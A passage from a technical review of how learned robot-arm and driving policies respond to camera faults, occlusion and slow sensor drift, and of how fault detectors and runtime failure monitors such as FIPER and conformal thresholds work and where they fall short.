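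Proprioception also made the motion safer in some conditions, but not all. When the wrist camera's image was black, GR00T came close to a joint limit in 20.7% of episodes with proprioception and 75.3% without it. But when the image was frozen, π0.5 made unintended contact in 19.5% of steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it. Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these gaps.

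### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues then ran π0.5 on a WidowX, a small robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials in each of ten conditions. The policy succeeded in all 10 trials with working cameras, 9 with the scene camera black, 5 with the scene camera frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. Without proprioception, it failed all 20 trials in which the scene camera was black or frozen.

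When the scene camera showed only black, the arm succeeded in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine it touched something other than its target, which it never did with working cameras. A test that counted only finished tasks would have scored this condition at 90% and missed both contacts. Unintended contact could matter more than a misplaced block when a person is nearby. With only ten trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

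On the real robot, frozen images did not consistently push the arm toward its joint limits. This may be because the robot's control software capped the size of each step and kept the joints inside their limits.

Suh and colleagues did not test whether the policies' outputs could have served as a warning. The erratic gripper commands under blackout might work as one. A camera freeze would be harder to catch this way, because the commands are almost normal for the first second.

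### A driving model that explains itself

A model that writes out its reasoning could in principle report that it cannot see. Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's ten-billion-parameter driving model, takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds, as 64 points, and a short written explanation, such as "slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking". According to NVIDIA's paper, *Alpamayo-R1*, part of the training rewarded consistency between the explanation and the driving.

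In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, tested how degraded images affect the model's path and explanation. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of synthetic damage, applied to all cameras at once. The path error (the average distance between the predicted points and where the car really went) was 2.00 metres with clean images.

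| Damage to the images | Path error | Explanations that changed | Paths that shifted by more than 5 m (total measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
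| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The last column needs some care. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measure the shift between the clean path and the damaged one as

$$\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{64}^2},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the two paths at point $t$. If every point moves by the same amount $d$, this comes to $8d$. A shift of "5 m" is then about 0.6 metres per point, or roughly 1.1 metres at the far end if the gap grows steadily. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that such a shift is enough to leave the lane several times over at highway speed, which does not follow from their measure. The table still shows that the average error hides a lot of movement, because a path can shift a long way without ending up much further from the true one.

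Some of the largest increases in error came in scenes where a mistake is dangerous. Scenes that involved following another vehicle had the lowest error with clean images, 1.75 metres, but damaged images raised it by up to 0.34 metres. In scenes with a stop signal, the error rose by up to 0.36 metres.

#### What the explanations contained

On the same 64-point measure, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. In one example, without noise, the model explained that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. With heavy noise, it lost track of that vehicle and explained that it was keeping its lane because nothing needed attention.

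The model's explanations gave no sign that the view was degraded. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model claimed a clear lane with the same confidence whether the images were clean or damaged. They don't report how many explanations they checked for expressions of doubt, so this is an observation rather than a measured rate. NVIDIA's training explanations tie each driving decision to its cause in the scene, a format that doesn't suit remarks about a fogged lens. This might partly explain why the model didn't mention the damage, though nobody has tested this.

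A change in the explanation could still warn an outside observer. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted any changed word as an alarm, which caught 64.7% of the large path shifts and gave false alarms in 10.2% of the other cases. The alarm became less accurate as the noise increased, going from 78.7% caught with 4.1% false alarms at the mildest level to 63.3% with 27.1% at the strongest. A car could not use this alarm as it stands, because the comparison requires a clean copy of the same image.

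Some explanations may also have changed for reasons that have little to do with what the model could see. Noise of strength 10 is typical of an ordinary image sensor and had no measurable effect on the average path error, yet it changed 18.1% of the explanations. The model picks its words partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the image can still change which of two almost equally likely sentences the model produces. However, they report that 98.9% of the changed explanations altered an action or an object, so few were only reworded.

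Darkness changed 39% of the explanations but shifted the average path error by only 0.05 metres, which was not statistically significant. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the path stays stable because the model relies on the record of the car's own motion. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a similar result for the camera-only version of its driving model, whose average path error was 0.39 metres with clean images and 0.40 metres with moderately dark ones. As with the partial copycat, these small changes may overstate robustness, because both tests measure the path only a few seconds ahead.

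### Driving on, with the errors fed back

Neither of these driving tests used the predicted path to drive a car, so one error could not lead to the next. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, let errors accumulate by having networks drive in VISTA, a simulator that builds camera views from recordings of real drives. They ran 100 episodes of up to 200 steps (6.7 seconds) for each condition and recorded success and infractions such as collisions. The networks were much smaller than Alpamayo R1 and produced only steering and throttle commands, so their output could not indicate uncertainty.

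The cameras in these tests work properly, but the scene changes. The networks in the table trained on rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the only road users. Mallak and Maalouf then changed the surroundings, season, weather, time of day or type of road user (cars or animals), one, two or three at a time.

| Network | Familiar conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
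| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer, one image | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, last 16 images | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Vision transformer on BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

For networks that process a single raw image, most of the drop in success came from the first change in conditions. City streets and night each cut success by about 31% on average, animals by 10% and rain by 7%. A switch from night to day cut success by 67%, so unfamiliar light is more of a problem than darkness itself.

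A controller's scores under two separate changes are a poor guide to how it will do when both occur together. Driving on city streets at night lowered performance by 28.6%, slightly less than either change did alone. The network built on BLIP-2, a large image model already trained on many other pictures, completed 60.6% of city drives by day and 84.8% by night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some useful edges.

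BLIP-2's features kept success close to 90%, but the network took 2.4 seconds to process each image, and the simulator produces 30 images a second. With features from CLIP, a faster image model, success averaged 86.4%, and the running time was about four times the plain transformer's 17 milliseconds.

Giving the transformer 16 images instead of one made it worse even in familiar conditions. This fits the copycat problem, but Mallak and Maalouf did not test that explanation.

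### Hidden objects, moved cameras and blur

Robot arms also lose information when an object blocks a working camera's view. Li and colleagues built 2,000 variants of LIBERO tasks by placing an extra object between the main camera and the object to grasp, the place to put it, or both. They kept a variant only if replaying the original demonstration step by step still completed the task, which showed that the added object did not make the task impossible. The models saw only the main camera view and ran 500 trials in each of four task groups.

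| Model | Success, ordinary tasks | Success, partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88% | 57% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 48% |
| π0 | 89% | 49% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 41% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, was the best of the five models on ordinary tasks but third when objects were hidden. On the longest tasks, all five fell to between 16% and 23%.

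The added object is unfamiliar and also blocks the view, so some of the loss could come from novelty. A second comparison suggests that hidden information matters more. Adding a real wrist view raised success by 2 to 8 points on the ordinary tasks and by 22 to 46 points on the tasks with hidden objects. A wrist camera that seems almost redundant in a tidy test can therefore be essential in a cluttered one, where its failure would reduce success far more.

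*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers a wider range of changes. Its benchmark has 10,030 task variants, including 1,599 with a moved or altered camera and 1,601 with degraded images, according to *DIVA* (2026), which also uses it. The policies train only on standard demonstrations and attempt each variant once. OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of the variants with a changed camera view, 8.1% of those with changed lighting and 15.2% of those with degraded images. OpenVLA-OFT did far better, with 56.4%, 88.7% and 75.8%. Li and colleagues' scores on ordinary tasks, 93% and 96%, are only a rough baseline because they come from separately trained models with a single camera.

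Newer models have closed much of this gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all variants for its own model, 2.1 points above π0.5. Changes of viewpoint remain difficult. The new model scored 60.9% on them, and the best competitor scored 75.8%.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also found that moving the camera lowers success. It tested GR00T N1.7, the version Suh and colleagues used, with each disturbance at three levels of severity. Success fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera's position shifted further. It was 66%, 64% and 31.5% with camera shake, and 67%, 64% and 47% with defocus blur. Changes in brightness had no consistent effect. Success fell most steeply with noise in the gripper's position, from 59.5% to 33.5% to 16.5%. If a policy falls back on proprioception when a camera fails, errors in that signal matter more.

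*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST under 17 perturbations, six of them to the camera images: noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour changes, rotation and shift. Across the tests π0 did best, 27.9 points ahead of OpenVLA. Moderate image damage harmed all three models less than errors in their own motor commands did. With noise of 2.5% of the maximum added to those commands, π0's success rate fell to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely.

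They conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. But the same percentage of error disturbs a motor command more than an image, because random errors across thousands of pixels partly cancel out, while a command has only a handful of numbers and each error moves the arm. The result still helps explain why a frozen camera is so damaging. π0 tolerated very little error in its commands, and an old image eventually makes them wrong in a consistent direction, whereas mild image noise leaves them roughly right.

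All four of these robot-arm studies score models on task success, so a policy that fails silently gets the same score as one that fails with a warning. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle faults outside the test. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, π0.5 completed about 86% of the variants in *LIBERO-Plus*, but that benchmark's seven kinds of change don't include a frozen camera. When one camera was frozen from the start, the π0.5 that Suh and colleagues trained completed less than 6% of its tasks.

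## Why some drift leaves no trace in the readings

A frozen camera leaves a clue because its frames stop changing. A slowly growing bias may leave none, since each reading looks normal and follows smoothly from the one before. Sometimes a better monitor would catch the bias, but in other cases the readings do not contain enough information for any monitor to detect it from them.

### When two histories give the same readings

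Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an exact condition for linear systems, whose response is proportional to whatever acts on them. They treat a fault as an unknown signal added to the motion or the readings, which covers failed sensors as well as deliberate tampering. Let $o(x, f, t)$ be the reading at time $t$ if the system starts in state $x$ with fault signal $f$. No monitor can detect the fault if there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

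$$o(x_1, f, t) = o(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{at all times } t.$$

The faulty readings equal those a healthy machine would give from some other starting state. A monitor has to give the same answer for the same readings, so if it raised an alarm for the faulty machine, it would also raise one for the healthy machine.

The condition also shows which sensor faults stay hidden. Suppose that without commands the state changes as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, and that a healthy reading is $Cx_t$. The controller receives the same readings in both histories, so it sends the same commands, and their effects cancel out of the comparison. This leaves

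$$f_t = CA^t(x_2 - x_1).$$

The right side is a sequence of readings that the healthy machine could produce while moving without commands. A sensor fault is therefore undetectable if it changes over time in the same way as those readings.

### A car with a drifting heading sensor

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s along a straight road and steers to keep its heading reading at zero. With steps of one second and angles in degrees,

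$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + d_t, \qquad o_t = x_t + b_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the true heading, $a_t$ is the turn the controller commands, and $b_t$ is the sensor's bias. Any turn the controller did not command, such as one caused by a crosswind or misaligned wheels, is $d_t$.

Suppose first that $d_t$ is zero and the sensor has a constant bias of 2 degrees. The car travels 2 degrees off course and moves sideways by 0.7 metres every second. Its readings and commands are the same as those of a car with an unbiased sensor driving straight on course, because a car left alone keeps any heading, including one that is 2 degrees off. Nothing in this sensor's data can therefore reveal the bias.

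If the bias appears during the drive, the reading jumps once and a monitor could catch the jump, but no trace remains afterward. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, calls a fault strongly detectable if its effect on the residual lasts as long as the fault does. Without this property, a constant fault may affect the residual only briefly.

Now let the bias grow by 0.1 degrees a second. To hold the reading at zero, the controller turns the car the other way at the same rate. After 60 seconds the car is 6 degrees off its heading, and its distance from the intended line is

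$$20 \times \frac{0.1\pi}{180} \times \frac{60^2}{2} \approx 63 \text{ metres}.$$

The reading stays near zero throughout. Even with a weaker controller that corrects half of the displayed error each second, the reading would settle at only 0.2 degrees. A passenger with closed eyes would probably not feel the turn either, because human balance organs do not register such slow rotation.

The steering commands do contain a clue, since the controller keeps commanding a turn while the reading shows none. A monitor could subtract the commanded turn from the change in the reading, which gives the residual

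$$r_t = (o_{t+1} - o_t) - a_t = d_t + (b_{t+1} - b_t).$$

With no disturbance, the residual $r_t$ is zero if the sensor is healthy and 0.1 degrees a second if it is drifting. But a car with a healthy sensor produces exactly the same residual if its wheels pull it to one side by 0.1 degrees a second. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, ignoring tyre slip, a front-wheel angle of only about 0.014 degrees causes such a pull. The monitor can detect the drift from the commands only if its model of the steering is accurate to roughly that level.

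The less a monitor knows about the steering, the more sensor faults it has to miss.

| What the monitor does not know about the steering | Biases that can stay hidden from the start |
|---|---|
| Nothing: its model is exact | Constant |
| A steady offset of unknown size | Constant, or growing at a steady rate |
| Any disturbance, varying freely | Any bias at all |

Varga gives a general test for the last row. Let $G_d$ describe how unknown disturbances affect the readings and $G_f$ how the fault does. A monitor can detect the fault only if

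$$\operatorname{rank}[\,G_d \;\; G_f\,] > \operatorname{rank}\,G_d,$$

where rank counts the independent ways in which the readings can respond. With a single heading reading, both sides equal 1, so the test fails. A disturbance can mimic any fault in that sensor.

Software that corrects for steering problems could conceal the drift further. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) gives a similar rank condition for estimating a constant fault in an actuator, such as a motor or a steering mechanism, from the readings. The car meets this condition, so an estimator could infer a steering offset of 0.1 degrees a second that fits all the data, even though the steering is fine. The error arises because the condition assumes a healthy sensor, and here the sensor is drifting.

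Deliberately swerving a little would not expose the bias, because the true heading and the reading would change by the same amount. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear systems, adding a test signal does not affect whether undetectable faults exist. A swerve would expose a frozen sensor, though, because its reading would not change. In nonlinear systems, the choice of manoeuvre matters more for *observability*, which is whether the readings can determine the state. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) notes that two states of a nonlinear system may give different outputs only under certain inputs.

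### What a second heading source adds

If the car also has a compass that does not share the fault, the difference between the two headings is $b_t$, regardless of the steering. The left side of Varga's test then rises to 2 while the right side stays at 1, so the fault becomes detectable.

Real sensors are noisy, so the alarm needs a threshold above zero. If it fires at a difference of 3 degrees, the car gets its warning after 30 seconds, when it is about 16 metres off course. For a threshold $\theta$, a drift rate $\rho$ (both in radians) and a speed $v$, the distance off course at the alarm is

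$$\frac{v\,\theta^2}{2\rho}.$$

The drift rate is in the denominator, so a slower drift takes the car further off course before the alarm.

| Drift rate | Time to a 3-degree alarm | Distance off course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree a second | 3 s | 1.6 m |
| 0.1 degrees a second | 30 s | 16 m |
| 0.05 degrees a second | 60 s | 31 m |
| 0.01 degrees a second | 300 s | 157 m |

Halving the threshold would cut the distance to a quarter but cause more false alarms. A position fix or a view of the lane markings would work better here than a second heading, because either measures the sideways error directly.

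When two heading sensors disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is wrong. According to Pasqualetti and colleagues, a monitor can always identify $k$ faulty components only if no set of up to $2k$ faulty components is undetectable. Two heading sensors with the same bias agree, so that pair of faults is undetectable, and a monitor cannot always identify even one faulty sensor. With three sensors, any two that share a bias still disagree with the third, so the monitor can identify a single fault.

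The extra source must also supply information that the existing sensors lack. Many drones and mobile robots navigate with cameras and an inertial measurement unit. If the robot and its surroundings were rotated together about the vertical, the images and inertial readings would stay the same. *Consistent Right-Invariant Fixed-Lag Smoother with Application to Visual Inertial SLAM* (2021) therefore treats absolute heading and position as impossible to determine from a camera and a consumer-grade inertial unit. *Multi-Visual-Inertial System* (2023) shows that adding more inertial units does not change this. A compass or a satellite receiver would provide some of the missing information.

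Navigation software can understate its uncertainty about quantities that its measurements can't determine. Tian, He and Hao (2025), in *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation*, describe an early experiment in which a stationary robot repeatedly measured its position relative to a landmark. The measurements contained no information about absolute heading, yet the software's reported uncertainty about heading shrank. The software approximates the geometry around its current estimate, and as that estimate changes, the approximations can make heading appear measurable when it isn't. A monitor triggered by growth in the reported uncertainty would then miss a heading error.

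Even a good reference takes time to expose a slow fault. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) compares a ship's satellite position with a separate estimate. The gap between them grows at the speed of the ship if the satellite position freezes, but only at the speed of the drift if the position drifts steadily, as it might when someone transmits false signals. For a ship moving at 10 m/s, a frozen position is 100 metres wrong after 10 seconds, whereas a drift of 0.1 m/s takes almost 17 minutes to reach the same error.

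A slow fault can also bias the reference used to detect it. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) checks a satellite by comparing the position estimate with one that leaves out that satellite's current measurement. Both estimates use data from the past 15 seconds, so a fault that began within that time has already biased both, and the comparison understates the error. In one test with an error growing at 2 m/s, the true position stayed within the calculated bounds, but the paper cautions that a single test does not establish protection in general.

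### Residuals from a learned world model

The car's residual came from a simple equation. A walking robot is much harder to describe, so some researchers instead use a world model, a network trained to predict the next readings from the current ones and the robot's actions. The residual is again the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

Some training methods produce a world model anyway. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains its policy largely on experience that a world model generates, and developers usually discard the world model afterwards. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. At every step it predicted the next 16 readings, and they later compared these with the real ones:

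$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{o}_{t+i} - o_{t+i}\right|.$$

Here $\hat{o}$ is a predicted reading. They averaged this error over the sensor channels and calculated a similar error for predicted reward. They assume that a situation the world model predicts badly is also unfamiliar to the policy, because both learned from the same data.

Their tests used abrupt changes. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated two-legged walker fell to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. Tripling the gear ratio in a simulated arm's elbow raised the average error from about 0.4 to 1.0. Hitting a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick produced a clear peak.

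The arm's error had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up a ball normally. A fixed limit low enough to catch the elbow fault would therefore have raised a false alarm first. The reward error also rose sharply after the fault, which might have helped to distinguish the fault from normal movement. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average. Domberg and Schildbach give no detection rates or false alarm rates.

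All of these were changes to the robot or its surroundings, and working sensors recorded the effects. Slow sensor drift is harder to detect, because the world model starts each prediction from a reading that is already biased. If the car took 20 readings a second, the bias would grow by 0.08 degrees over 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds, and the residual would be about the same whether the total bias was 1 degree or 6. A large bias might still show up if it made readings inconsistent with each other, for example if the measured forward speed did not match the movement of the legs.

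Averaging can hide even an abrupt change. In a follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a model car to make it slip. The reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged residual barely moved, even though the residual for turning speed alone had a clear peak.

The follow-up also has an alarm rule that could miss gradual change. It raises an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. If the residual rises at a constant rate throughout the rolling window, the latest value is only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the mean. A steeper rise doesn't change this, because it also increases the standard deviation. A fast rise can trigger the alarm soon after it starts, while most of the window still holds normal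 values, but a slow one may go unnoticed unless a random spike crosses the limit. Comparing the residual with a fixed baseline from before the fault avoids this problem.

### Testing gradual drift

The preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) used such a baseline to test how fast a drift must be before it shows up in a world model's residuals. The experiments used four simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each had a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a separate world model, a three-layer network that predicted the next reading. The residual was the squared prediction error at each step.

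Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and served as the baseline. From step 300, Hong added a growing offset to the readings related to velocity. The offset's direction stayed fixed, and its size after $t$ steps of drift was $\varepsilon t$, where $\varepsilon$ is the intensity setting. Hong tested 16 intensities from 0.0001 to 0.5 and ran 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

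Three families of detector watched the residual:

- The "Doubt Index" smoothed the error over time and compared it with the baseline, raising an alarm after it had stayed too high for a set number of consecutive steps.
- The variance detector measured how much the error fluctuated within 50-step windows, and needed five high windows in a row.
- The percentile detector compared unsmoothed errors with the top 5% or 1% of baseline errors, using five-step windows.

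Hong reports that every detector had a sharp threshold of drift intensity, almost never firing below it and almost always firing above it. The table gives the thresholds for different settings of the Doubt Index. The last column multiplies each threshold by 700, the number of steps with drift, to show how large the offset would be by the end of a full episode.

| Robot | Baseline error | Threshold intensity | Offset after 700 steps |
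|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |

Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but the offset keeps growing until the episode ends. If detection depends mainly on the offset's size, a drift at half the threshold intensity would take about twice as long to detect. The threshold would then depend partly on episode length, which was 1,000 steps in all the experiments.

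Some of the lowest thresholds may also reflect false alarms. Hong treated an intensity of 0.0001 as practically no drift and measured false alarms there, but this is also the lowest threshold for Ant. On Walker2d, the detectors fired in 12% to 44% of episodes at that intensity. With a correction for these false alarms, all the Doubt Index settings gave a Walker2d threshold of about 0.002.

A more accurate world model did not lower the threshold. Hong trained networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per layer. On HalfCheetah the baseline error fell from 0.254 to 0.163 and then 0.145, but the detection curves hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the Doubt Index dividing by the baseline's standard deviation, so that only the relative size of the error matters. This explanation works only if a better model shrinks the effect of the drift along with the noise, and it is not obvious why it would.

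The experiment may have been too coarse to show a difference. Because the error is squared, the 43% fall in baseline error would lower the detectable offset by only about a quarter if the drift's effect stayed the same. The 16 intensities spanned a factor of 5,000, so each was on average about 1.8 times the one below it, although they were closer together near the expected thresholds.

Baseline accuracy was also a poor guide to the threshold across robots. Hopper had by far the lowest prediction error but the highest threshold. Within a single robot, a formula based on the detector's settings explained 89% to 97% of the variation in the threshold on three robots and 78% on Walker2d. One formula for all four explained only 45%. A developer would therefore need to measure how the residual responds to drift on the actual robot.

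### Is periodic drift invisible?

Hong also tested an offset that swings back and forth every 100 steps, and reports that no detector on any robot could see it at any intensity. The preprint calls this a fundamental limit of monitoring by prediction error. The two kinds of drift were

$$\text{growing: } \varepsilon t, \qquad \text{periodic: } \varepsilon \sin(2\pi \times 0.01\,t).$$

At the same setting, the growing offset reaches $700\varepsilon$, while the periodic one never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The periodic offset also changes more slowly, by at most $0.063\varepsilon$ per step, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the growing one.

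In a comparison on HalfCheetah at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the growing drift raised the power of the error signal to 201.6 times its baseline, while the periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. But the growing offset had reached 7 by the end and the periodic one never exceeded 0.01, so the comparison mostly shows that a much larger fault is easier to detect.

The detectors use squared errors from individual steps, and squares cannot cancel. This contradicts the preprint's explanation that the drift is hidden because positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. The detectability condition gives no reason to expect the drift to be hidden either. With an exact model, a periodic sensor fault stays hidden only if the machine's free motion has the same frequency.

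The difference in size does not fully explain the difference in detection. At the highest setting, the periodic offset peaked at 0.5, whereas the most sensitive detectors caught a growing offset on HalfCheetah that reached only about 0.2. The periodic offset also stayed above half its peak for about 33 steps at a time, longer than any Doubt Index setting required. So either periodic drift is somewhat harder to detect or the lowest thresholds are misleading.

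The Walker2d result has another problem. Detectors that fire in at least 12% of episodes without drift should fire about as often when a drift is invisible, but Hong reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero. The two figures cannot both be right unless the two experiments counted alarms differently. A fair test would give the periodic offset an amplitude similar to the size the growing offset reaches.

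### Falling before the alarm

With Hopper, by contrast, the fault may well be detectable, but the robot fails too soon. At an intensity of 0.05, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, when the offset had reached only about 1.25, and no detector fired. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and says detection typically needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began.

According to the preprint, detectors catch drifts just above Hopper's threshold, miss moderate ones because the robot falls first, and catch very large ones, which are obvious within a few steps. This contradicts the simple rise from no detection to near-certain detection that Hong reports for all four robots. An intensity of 0.05 is at least four times Hopper's highest threshold, so almost every detector should have fired. Hopper's threshold may be high partly because the robot leaves so little time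 for detection.

Hopper was also unreliable to begin with, falling in about half of episodes with almost no drift. Drift raised that to more than 99% at nearly all intensities, but a policy this fragile is a poor guide to how much time a well-trained robot would have. Walker2d showed the problem only mildly, and HalfCheetah and Ant did not show it at all.

Research on satellite navigation includes such deadlines in the detection problem. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) sets a maximum acceptable detection delay and aims to minimize the chance of missing a fault within it, rather than the average delay. By that standard, an alarm 50 steps after the drift starts is too late for a robot that falls after 25 steps, but acceptable for one that stays up for several hundred.

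Hong concludes that fragile robots need external monitoring because no internal monitor can respond in time, but the experiments do not establish that for internal monitors in general. The detectors checked only prediction error, and the variance detector also had to fill 50-step windows. A limit on how far the robot may lean might have triggered earlier, since the drift affected only the velocity readings. The experiments also used small networks without memory and an artificial offset in a fixed direction, so the thresholds may be quite different for a camera that gradually fogs or a world model that remembers earlier readings.

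## How runtime monitors judge that a controller is failing

Hong's detectors raised an alarm when the readings departed from a prediction. Most monitors for learned robot arms have the broader purpose of warning that the robot will fail at its task, whatever the cause. At each step, such a monitor reduces some data about the controller to one number, called a score, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in the data they use.

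| Data | What raises the score | What the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | Little resemblance to readings from successful runs | A failure in a familiar-looking scene |
| The proposed actions | Actions that are scattered or contradict the previous plan | A policy that commits steadily to the wrong action |
| The network's internal activity | Activity like that in earlier failed runs | A failure unlike the earlier ones |
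| Video of the robot | A second model's opinion that the task is not progressing | A fast or visually subtle error |

### Unfamiliar readings

A monitor can learn what readings look like in successful runs and treat anything very different as a warning. This approach needs no examples of failure, which are hard to collect because failures can damage the robot and there are many ways to fail.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor built on this principle. Of the several scores compared, one called logpZO worked best. For this score, a network learns to turn readings from successful runs into vectors $z$ that look like Gaussian noise, with a likelihood proportional to $e^{-|z|^2/2}$. Unfamiliar readings tend to produce unusually long vectors, so the score is $|z|^2$.

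Unfamiliar readings don't always lead to failure. In one test, a real robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. The training data contained neither condition. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports a test in which two simulated mobile robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. They succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared image features with those from successful runs flagged every run, including the successful ones, so their alarms were useless for telling failure from success.

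### FIPER, step by step

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition. Its monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the readings are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also scattered. Like FAIL-Detect, FIPER learns only from successful runs.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its output for any reading is arbitrary but fixed. The predictor network $f$ trains to reproduce those outputs on readings from successful runs. The score for a reading $o$ is the distance between the two outputs:

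$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert.$$

The predictor has learned roughly what the target outputs for familiar readings, so the score is low on those. It has not been trained on unfamiliar readings, so there the two outputs usually differ more. Both networks receive the policy's internal encoding of the reading. Römer and colleagues found that this encoding worked much better than raw pixels, probably because it leaves out visual detail that does not affect the policy.

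The other half of FIPER looks at the actions. The policies in these tests generate actions from random noise, so the same reading can produce a different chunk of actions each time. At every decision, FIPER generates between 30 and 256 chunks from the same reading, depending on the task. For each future step in the chunk, it divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells and finds the fraction $p_c$ of samples in each cell $c$. The entropy of that step is

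$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

and the score is the sum of $E$ over all the steps in the chunk.

Suppose a policy generates 32 samples for one future step. If they all fall in the same cell, $E$ is 0. If half fall in one cell to the left of an obstacle and half in one cell to the right, $E$ is 1. If every sample falls in a different cell, $E$ is 5. The split around the obstacle is harmless because either route works and each sample clearly follows one of them.

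A monitor based on variance, a simpler measure, would wrongly give a higher score to a policy with two clear options than to one whose samples are spread evenly over the same range. If half the samples are 10 cm to the left of centre and half are 10 cm to the right, the variance is 100 cm². If they are spread evenly over the same 20 cm, it is only about 33 cm².

FIPER then adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so that one odd frame has little effect. With $\eta_O$ for the total from the readings, $\eta_A$ for the total from the actions, and $\gamma_O$ and $\gamma_A$ for their thresholds, the alarm rule is

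$$\text{alarm if } \eta_O > \gamma_O \text{ and } \eta_A > \gamma_A.$$

### Setting the threshold

FIPER, FAIL-Detect and several other monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration. In its simplest form, an engineer runs the policy until it has succeeded $M$ times, notes the highest score in each successful run, and sorts those scores. For a target false alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest, with

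$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a 5% target, $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. That score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th score, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the target.

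Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on false alarms regardless of how good the monitor's score is. A monitor that gave every run a random score would have the same guarantee, and it would catch about 4% of failures. Catching failures depends on whether the score rises when the robot is failing, and a guarantee about that would require data from failed runs.

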